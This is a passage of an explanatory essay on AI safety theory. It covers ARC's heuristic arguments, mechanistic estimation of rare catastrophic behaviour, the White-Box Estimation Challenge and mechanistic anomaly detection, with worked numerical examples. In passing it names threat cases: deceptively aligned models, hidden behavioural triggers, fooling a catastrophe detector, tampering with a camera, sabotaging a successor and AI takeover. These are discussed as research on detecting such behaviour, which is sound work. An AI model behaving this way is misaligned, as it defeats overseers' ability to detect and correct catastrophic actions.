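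Manheim makes a different case, that foundational work helps near-term work. He argues that many machine learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. Corrigibility is a fair example, because theorists described an agent's incentive to prevent shutdown before there were models on which anyone could test it. This history is good evidence that the early work was useful, but weaker evidence that new foundational work will be, because people may have already found the problems that were easiest to notice.

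Manheim also doubts that theorists can easily switch. Someone who is good at mathematical logic may be mediocre at experiments on neural networks, so the field might gain little from the switch. This is less of a problem for near-term theory, since much of it is mathematics, but singular learning theory and the complexity theory behind debate also take time to learn. Near-term theory has also not proved useful in practice, as Resolution acknowledges, although it relies heavily on that theory and on automating the research. For now, it is reasonable to hope that theorists can do useful work on current systems, more so in some programmes than in others.

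### A worked example

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these disagreements interact. Suppose foundational work needs 15 years, has a 20% chance of getting them, and would then have a 10% chance of success. Suppose near-term theory needs three years, has a 70% chance of getting them, and would then have a 5% chance of success. Success means the same gain in safety in both cases.

| Illustrative case | Chance of enough time | Chance of success, given the time | Overall chance |
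|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, 15 years | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Near-term theory, 3 years | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Foundations, if AI cuts 15 years to 3 | 70% | 10% | 7% |

Without AI's help, near-term theory is the better choice. If AI cuts foundational work from 15 years to three, foundational work becomes twice as good a choice as near-term theory. It becomes the better choice once its chance of finishing in time exceeds 35%. If that chance rises linearly from 20% when the work takes 15 years to 70% when it takes three, it reaches 35% when the work takes about eleven and a half years. On these numbers, a fairly small speed-up is enough to favor foundational work.

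However, the speed-up is limited if AI accelerates only the proofs and people still choose the definitions at their old pace. If definitions take six of the 15 years, even instant proofs leave six years of work. Foundations then have about a 58% chance of finishing and still beat near-term theory, at nearly 6% overall. If definitions take 12 of the 15 years, foundations reach only about 3.3% overall and near-term theory stays slightly ahead. To favour near-term theory, a sceptic about automation would have to believe that choosing definitions takes more than three quarters of the time.

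Nesov's disagreement with the commenter can be included in the same calculation. Without a speed-up, work on foundations runs out of time 80% of the time. If an unfinished theory keeps a tenth of the value of a finished one, it adds 0.8 percentage points, for a total of 2.8%, and near-term theory remains ahead. If it keeps a fifth, the total is 3.6%, and foundations are slightly ahead. The comparison can therefore depend on a guess about this fraction, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. Unfinished near-term theory would also deserve some credit, which would shift the comparison back in its favor.

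A long international pause on frontier AI would help foundational work by raising the 20%. Theorists could arguably wait for the pause before returning to foundational work, if enough people still knew the subject.

AI that speeds up theory will probably also speed up AI development, so the 7% is probably too high. Suppose faster development reduces the chance of having three years from 70% to 30%. The overall chance for foundations, which take three years, then falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also shortens near-term theory to one year, and there is a 60% chance of having that year, near-term theory has a 3% chance too.

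## Heuristic arguments: predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC's programme begins with the practical problem that an AI model might do something catastrophic so rarely that developers never see it in testing. Suppose people use a model a billion times a day, and each use has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The model would cause about one catastrophe a day, yet a test on a million random inputs would have only a 0.1% chance of showing the danger.

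ARC describes a simple scheme for training such behaviour away. Developers first build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several AI systems working together, that marks each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average mark over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of a catastrophe. Developers then search for kinds of input that raise this average, and train the model to lower it. The scheme has two main weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and nobody can measure a very small average by running the model on random inputs. To address the measurement problem, ARC proposes heuristic arguments, which are step-by-step estimates that assume quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they would be related.

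### Three conditions, each one in a million

In ARC's example, the detector marks an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who has studied the structure of the model and the detector knows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10^−18, and random sampling would take about 10^18 trials to find one. Testing a single condition takes about a million trials, so someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability with about three million.

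Three million trials would give a rough figure, since each condition would turn up about once. With 300 million, developers could measure each probability to within about 10%, still using less than a billionth of the trials that direct sampling takes.

This saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one unusual kind of prompt made all three hold at once. Separate tests would give the same three probabilities, but the true chance of a catastrophe would be 10^−6. At a billion uses a day, that means a thousand catastrophes a day instead of one in nearly three million years.

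### The presumption of independence

Nobody can prove independence for most quantities inside a real network, so ARC uses a rule called the presumption of independence. It treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for a relation, and corrects the estimate when a reason turns up. This is one way of handling what agent foundations researchers call logical uncertainty.

ARC illustrates the rule with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three factors and scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 numbers will typically be off by about 0.01. The heuristic approach starts from the presumption that half the numbers score +1 and that the scores are unrelated, which gives an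 initial estimate of zero. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically only about 0.00003 from zero, so the initial estimate is some 300 times closer than the sample and takes no calculation.

When ARC published this example in June 2026, mathematicians had proved that the scores are evenly balanced in the long run, but not that they are unrelated. ARC noted that the lack of relation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November. Strictly, the hypothesis implies that the running total of the scores grows hardly faster than it would for coin tosses. The estimate relies on this kind of consequence, though this bound doesn't rule out every pattern among the scores.

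ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but claims that each failure has a reason, which a better argument could include. This claim is hard to refute on its own, because any failure might only mean that nobody has found the better argument yet. That is one reason to measure the estimates against random sampling, as ARC now does.

### Working through a tiny network

The same presumption gives a way to follow a network layer by layer without running it. In an example small enough to work through by hand, the input x comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The network uses ReLU, a common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It has two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its output is ReLU(2a − b).

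We can calculate the average output exactly and use it for comparison. When x is positive, b is zero and the output is 2x. When x is negative, a is zero, so 2a − b is negative and the output is zero. The average of ReLU(x) is 0.399, so the average output is twice that, or 0.798.

Someone who hadn't noticed this might estimate the output from averages alone. Both a and b average 0.399, so 2a − b does too. Applying the final ReLU to that average gives 0.399, which is half the right answer. The estimate is too low because 2a − b varies, and ReLU sets its negative values to zero, which raises the average.

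The version of mean propagation that works here tracks each neuron's average and variance and assumes that the neurons are independent. Each hidden neuron has variance 0.341, so 2a − b has variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 = 1.704. If we also treat 2a − b as normally distributed, its average after ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are its average and standard deviation before ReLU, φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. This gives 0.744.

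But a and b are not independent, because they are never positive at the same time. The average of their product is 0, so their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Covariance propagation includes this covariance, which raises the variance of 2a − b to 1.704 + 4 × 0.159 = 2.341. The same formula now gives 0.830.

This estimate is too high because 2a − b isn't normally distributed. The network doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones at their original size, so the distribution is lopsided. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe such departures. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure lopsidedness and the fourth-order ones measure how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. The third cumulant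 of 2a − b is 2.720. Correcting for it means subtracting (2.720/6) × (μ/σ²) × 0.252, where 0.252 is the height at zero of the bell curve fitted to 2a − b. This lowers the estimate by about 0.019, to 0.811. A similar correction for the fourth cumulant brings it to 0.801.

| What the estimate keeps | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 0.399 | −0.399 |
| Averages and variances, neurons presumed independent | 0.744 | −0.053 |
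| Averages, variances and covariances | 0.830 | +0.033 |
| Cumulants up to third order | 0.811 | +0.013 |
| Cumulants up to fourth order | 0.801 | +0.003 |
| Exact answer | 0.798 | |

Cumulant propagation repeats these steps through every layer. It uses each layer's cumulants to approximate those of the next, and the first cumulant of the last layer is the estimated average output. The amount of computation grows quickly, since a layer of n neurons has about n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants. Errors also carry over from each layer to the next. So most of the design work is deciding which terms to keep.

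### What counts as mechanistic

ARC calls estimates like these mechanistic, meaning that they come from the network's weights without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. ARC shows how strict this is with a network whose inputs are strings of n bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. An estimate based on sampling would be 1. Given only this information, a mechanistic estimate must be 100/2^n, or about one in ten million for 30-bit inputs. It counts the 100 tested outputs as 1 and leaves the others at 0, because nothing known about the network's structure connects them to the tested ones.

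This strictness looks perverse if the network really does return 1 every time. ARC answers that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and that an estimator with that explanation should answer 1. ARC is this strict because of deceptive alignment. Extrapolating from a hundred good outputs assumes that the network will keep behaving well, which is what is in doubt.

The restriction also applies inside the network. ARC won't let an estimator assume that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 inputs, or extrapolate from samples of any more complex quantity derived from the network. Otherwise the deception might move to whichever part people were sampling. ARC does allow random choices about what to examine. In the prime factor example, an estimator may pick m numbers at random and compute their scores, but it then has to divide the total by 2^30 rather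 than by m.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC sometimes counts an algorithm as mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, but the prime factor example shows that this isn't quite right. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough in practice about what counts. That may be enough to guide their own research, but the lack of a definition makes their central conjecture hard to settle. To refute it, someone would have to prove that no mechanistic estimator can do a certain job, which is impossible without specifying exactly which algorithms are mechanistic.

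### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that, given a suitable explanation of a model, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computation. ARC's more exact version says that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the number of weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

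- It takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

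Sampling is hard to beat because random samples are nearly always representative, whatever the network is like. An example shows why reasoning from the weights might do as well. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too big to be chance. About 10,000 samples would reveal it. ARC's intuition is that the gap must have a cause that can be explained. For instance, different parts of the circuit might reuse the same bits, producing correlations that the simple argument leaves out.

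Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit just happens to return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them, for no deeper reason. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations, in about a tenth of the runs. If it has time for only 512 runs, it can check 512 combinations and assume that half of the rest return 1. Its squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a small gain compared with the one in the three-condition example. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

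Under the first version of the principle, an explanation could simply contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by dividing the network's input into a "context" c and a remainder x. The estimator now has to give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and ARC compares its error, averaged over all contexts, with the error from sampling. For a chatbot, the context might be the developer's instructions and the remainder might be what the user types. A context of k bits has 2^k possible values, so a short explanation can't list the answer for each one and has to describe something about the network that helps with all of them.

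Even with this repair, the principle requires only that a good explanation exist, which is little use to a developer who can't find it. The "train and explain" version adds a second algorithm that runs alongside training and must produce the explanation. This algorithm has access to the same random choices as the training algorithm and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator's error then has to match that of sampling when averaged over the randomness of training too. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the cost of development would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

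The estimator doesn't check the explanation, so the guarantee depends on the algorithm that wrote it. ARC thinks that checking would add time proportional to the number of weights, which would be too slow for a large model. People don't have to understand the explanation either. It could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, whereas most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can follow.

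Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the principle would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths of each network's strategy.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues show something much more modest, but it is a clear case of mechanistic estimates beating sampling. They study multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which each neuron receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where the width n is the number of neurons in a layer. This is a standard starting point for training. The inputs are also normally distributed.

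The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights. Much of the earlier theory of random networks instead fixes the input and describes how the output varies from one set of random weights to another. A developer can use that theory to learn what is typical of such networks, but not how a particular network behaves.

Cumulant propagation is more accurate in wider networks because each neuron adds up n small contributions from the previous layer, and a sum of many weakly related contributions is close to normally distributed. Covariances between different neurons shrink roughly as 1/√n. The algorithm therefore starts from a good approximation, and the corrections get smaller at each order. If it keeps cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, so at third order, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth.

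ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but a straightforward version fails here. It is safe to drop the small terms that relate two different neurons, but a neuron's variance, which relates it to itself, stays the same size however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once separately and more exactly. For odd orders, they also keep one number that summarises the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling in wide networks.

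To reach a squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or n²/ε² steps in total. The best algorithm takes about n/ε² steps, which is faster by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers, wide enough networks, and squared errors of order 1/n² or smaller. Much of the speed comes from storing the higher cumulants compressed. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations, but the experiments mostly use ReLU.

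The proof ignores constant factors, so a factor of n guarantees nothing at a particular width. Wu and colleagues therefore tested networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the right answers. With four hidden layers, the compressed algorithms were roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling, and slightly more than 100 times in some cases. This advantage held across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more efficient. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than chance would, was at most about 10 times more efficient than ordinary sampling.

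The test closest to the safety problem was estimating low probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. That many samples provide almost no information about events much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events about a hundred times rarer, or roughly one in 570,000, and it kept beating every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

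These rare events were in the far tail of a nearly normal distribution. A network with random weights has no hidden trigger, unlike a model that misbehaves only when it detects the year 2032. The result shows that rarity alone doesn't prevent a mechanistic estimate, but it is weak evidence about triggers learned in training.

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use it in place of sampled data. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suspect the estimates got worse as training moved the student away from random weights. If the method worked for trained networks, it could teach a model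 to avoid a dangerous event that never appeared in its training data.

Depth is a serious limit. At eight hidden layers and width 256, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so a deeper network may need to be wider to get the same accuracy. No one yet knows how to match sampling when depth grows in step with width. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware, so this may be easier to fix than the problem with depth.

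### Other random problems and a failed shortcut

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried the same approach on random problems with little or no connection to networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several. One is to estimate what share of a high-dimensional sphere lies on the chosen side of all k random planes through its centre, which is equivalent to estimating how often k neurons in a single random layer are all active. Another is to estimate how many ways there are to satisfy a random logical formula. A third is to estimate the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, a quantity like the determinant but with no minus signs.

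Each of these is the average of a long product. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern of exact steps and simplifications. The methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on every problem except the permanent, where they are further behind. These successes make it less likely that the result on wide networks was luck, although all the problems are random and most have a lot of symmetry.

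ARC also hoped to work around the lack of a definition of "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The idea is to add up an estimator's squared error over larger and larger budgets. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with N samples, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so an estimator with a finite total must improve slightly faster than sampling. Having a finite total is a purely formal property. If such an estimator always existed, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for one and hoped that it would be mechanistic.

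The conjecture is very likely false. In a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and ARC verified it in Lean. Hilton and colleagues found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including random logical formulas. But quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often has a finite total too, and it isn't mechanistic, so having a finite total could never have served as a definition of "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample doesn't refute. That is fair, but the principle now lacks the formal substitute that would have made it easier to test.

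ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the start, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. Near-term theory therefore shows the same division that slows agent foundations, in which AI can produce proofs but people still have to supply the concepts.

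### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest on random networks in May 2026. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, allows any method, including sampling, and contestants may use AI to develop theirs. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, counts arithmetic operations instead of time, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

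The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and the leading entries seem to have built on ARC's third-order algorithm. Phase 1 kept the width and raised the depth to 32 layers. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant wrote with help from a language model, surveys the published entries. It describes an improved cumulant method by a group called Team Puffi. The method's error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm, but still about eight times that of a sampling rule that runs the network on some 66,000 carefully spaced inputs.

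That comparison is less unfavourable to Team Puffi's method than it sounds, because the sampling rule used well over a hundred times as much computation. Team Puffi's method used about half a billion operations, less than 0.2% of the budget, and sampling would probably have lost with as little computation. But the contest gives only a limited bonus for unused computation, and the cumulant methods could not make good use of the rest. ARC's fourth-order algorithm needed about 200 times as much computation as Team Puffi's method and had nearly twice the error.

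Combining the approaches worked better. Team Puffi's main entry corrected a sampling estimate with an analysis of the first nine layers, which reduced the error by about 18%. Another contestant proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed set of the same number of inputs could do noticeably better than the carefully spaced ones, provided no input has a negative weight in the average. Large gains in accuracy would therefore have to come from other methods, such as ones that use the particular network's weights.

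For Phase 2, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1 to 8 in Phase 1 to 1 to 64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's algorithms had already beaten sampling. A win for cumulant methods in Phase 2 would therefore do little to answer the doubt about depth that Phase 1 raised.

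## From random networks to trained models: what heuristic arguments still lack

ARC's clearest successes involve networks that nobody has trained. To get from there to the models that companies deploy, ARC hopes to follow four steps:

1. Watch a model as it trains and detect each new piece of structure that forms in the weights.
2. Turn the structure into "advice", ARC's word for the explanation that an estimator receives along with the weights.
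3. Give the advice to a mechanistic estimator, together with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. This includes indirect routes, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successor.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

Because the estimate comes from the weights, it could reflect what the model would do on inputs that developers never try. But training the model to lower the estimate would also reward changes that only made the estimate wrong, so the estimator would have to be very robust to them.

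| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | Beat sampling on wide, fairly shallow networks |
| Estimators for trained networks | Partial progress on a special two-layer case |
| Turning structure into advice | "Half-baked", with no non-trivial example fully understood |
| Handling real-world inputs | Very little concrete work so far |
| Deciding what behaviour to reward | Perhaps the most neglected part |
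| Checking that outputs look good for the right reasons | Optional, and nobody can state it precisely |

The two-layer case suggests what advice might look like. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation probably fails here, because training can make the high-order cumulants large and the method drops them. ARC instead supplies tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes, and believes that a second algorithm could learn these tables during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the tables. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

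ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. Hilton reported that the methods using the models' internals did better than plain random sampling but worse than the best black-box methods. ARC then moved to random networks, where the theory is simpler.

### Two bets about explanations

Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation. Mathematician Timothy Gowers has a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle, which says that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof.

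ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand would be expected to do so, and the chance that none did would be about e^−1024, or 1 in 10^445. Yet in some circuits none do. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the ten zeros into ten ones, and the reason is easy to see from the circuit itself.

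ARC conjectures that a fast program could check such reasons. Every circuit with the property would have some reasonably short advice that makes the program accept it, while 99% of random circuits would have none. The program may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC is betting that heuristic arguments can be short even when proofs can't, because they don't have to be correct every time.

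ARC expects that the conjecture cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Someone might still refute the conjecture, and ARC says a refutation could make it lose confidence that networks are explainable and change direction.

David Matolcsi finds the principle dubious but not absurd. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted its plan. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain highly regular grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for why. Under the principle, ARC had to believe that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the reason it was true.

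Christiano's other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He thinks the first bet is very likely right, but gives this one less than even odds. His evidence is that mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can also explain the behaviours it finds. The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians choose what to work on, and the patterns they notice may be unusually easy to explain. ARC had already acknowledged in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that the plan effectively requires progress in interpretability. Cost matters too, since few companies would pay a hundred times the price of training for an explanation.

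### Why ARC wants to watch training

Cryptography gives a reason to build the explanation during training instead of looking for it afterwards. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation*, researchers proved in 2001 that the ideal form, which reveals nothing beyond the program's outputs, is impossible. They then turned to indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might sort a list by a method simple enough for a student to follow, and the other by a convoluted one. Since their obfuscated versions look alike, nobody could feasibly recover the simple method from the first.

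Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) how to obfuscate programs in this way if four assumptions about hard mathematical problems hold. A network is also a program, so in the worst case its finished weights could have structure that no feasible analysis would reveal.

Nobody has shown that gradient descent does anything like this. Even deliberate obfuscation is still impractical. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and a much faster one that relies on less tested assumptions is still infeasible. The argument therefore counts against methods that must work on every possible set of weights, but much less against methods that only have to work on the weights that training produces.

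Watching training could also handle the worst case, because anyone who watches an obfuscator run also sees the original program. ARC hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice will come to include it. Suppose a model learns that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows this. An estimator without that fact would rate a plan to sell the refrigerant as harmless. If the advice had picked up the fact during training, the estimator could account for the danger.

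ARC's best guess about the form of the advice comes from AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could recreate the network, but only by repeating the training. The advice might include this program and a series of others, each longer than the last but faster at recreating the network. Describing a network's structure might then be much the same as describing how it came about, though ARC says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

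Matolcsi points out that a company might stop training models from scratch and only further train a base model from years before. ARC would then have missed the stage when most of the structure formed, and might have to ask the company to start again.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi worries most about which facts need explaining at all. Given "Barack", a language model tends to continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history rather than in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact about the data. But if an explanation may include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", and could then miss deception.

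Demanding deeper explanations creates a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not how the two are related. An algorithm rewarded for deep explanations might try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception. In 2025 ARC had no good way to direct the search.

Christiano's 2026 reply separates facts about the data, which an estimator may learn from examples, from facts about the computation, which it must derive from the network's own arithmetic. For instance, it may learn from examples that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC was once willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but it now expects to derive how much losing the queen lowers a network's chance of winning. Christiano also argues that a learner that prefers simple facts about the data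 would never adopt "this model always behaves well", because stating that fact means describing the whole model. The advice given to the estimator only has to cover the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator works out finer details of behaviour as it gets more computing power.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, and easier to refute. Christiano admits that it is also more demanding, because ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward pattern in the computation as a brute fact. An ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the problem of real data, since any model worth worrying about learns from such data.

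ARC is willing to learn about the data by sampling because nothing has optimised the world to fool the people studying it, unless someone has poisoned the data. For example, nobody could deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC would measure the frequency and then reason mechanistically about what the model does with such requests.

Here is a small example of why this could help. Suppose a model fails on inputs above 3, and the inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an average that is 0, though we don't know it. The true failure rate is 0.135%. If we sample 100 inputs and count the failures, we have an 87% chance of seeing none, and the typical error is about 0.37 percentage points. If we instead use the same inputs to estimate the average, then calculate the area of the curve above 3, the typical error is about 0.05 points. The second method is more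 accurate because it uses the fact that the inputs follow a bell curve. If the true curve had a fatter tail, the calculation could be badly wrong, and nobody knows the equivalent curve for everything people type into a chatbot.

Models also use tools and deal with people. Matolcsi notes that we explain much of the world by goals. For example, there is food in the shop because competent employees want to keep the shelves full. But "the camera shows the diamond because a competent AI wants it to" is true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Christiano accepts a version of this objection. If an aligned AI builds another AI, ARC's methods won't guarantee that the new one is aligned too.

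### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The replies to Matolcsi would be more convincing if ARC could explain small trained networks that involve no real-world data. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of such networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. ARC has focused on the ones that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a mechanistic estimate of how often the network gets the answer right.

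One network with 10 parameters takes two numbers, x and y, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether ax − by is positive, where the positive coefficients a and b change between six regions of the plane. In four regions, the difference between a and b can't cause a mistake. In the other two, a and b should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gets some pairs of very close numbers wrong. A handful of calculations then gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

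ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of each fact checked along the way and any surprise left over in the result. The total must not exceed the amount of selection that training applied. For the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard.

Checking every region soon becomes impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling. It then worked hard on a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and finds the second largest 95.3% of the time. Some of the network's 16 neurons track the largest number seen so far with one position left out, which is a sensible way to do this task. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand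 that is right 99% of the time. But it could make sense of only five neurons in the trained network, and couldn't use what it had learned to estimate that network's accuracy well.

Later in 2026, Christiano said that explaining these networks would still be a huge milestone. Someone who had worked on the White-Box Estimation Challenge replied that their private tool had already done it, and that its estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy matched the estimate from random sampling to six decimal places. Such a close match is a reason for doubt, because sampling has random error and a genuine calculation from the weights should give a slightly different result. The tool may have only sorted the mistakes in that sample into categories.

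### Good outputs for the wrong reasons

Even an accurate estimate of how often the catastrophe detector fires would not cover a model that fools the detector. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection for this problem. Developers would first explain why a model's outputs look good during training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new output that looks good. If the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and now shows one because the model has tampered with the camera, the old explanation should no longer apply.

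If it worked, this would deal with deceptive alignment and with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. But ARC has no mathematical statement of it, and the 2026 account expresses doubt that anyone there could spell out how it would work. ARC has mostly put the work on hold while it tries to explain ordinary good performance. The method might also raise false alarms, since a harmless but unusual request could work through a mechanism that never came up in training.

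Christiano has suggested a partial substitute, in which developers would use the estimator to predict what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated the incident at the most revealing moment. A model that hid its actions from the camera might not be able to hide them from that investigation. He thinks making such predictions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but would be far from foolproof.

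### A long shot with an early test

Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. One commenter thought this too optimistic because, in practice, companies mostly use more reinforcement learning. Christiano also expects that existing methods could fail because they are poorly implemented, even if they would work in principle.

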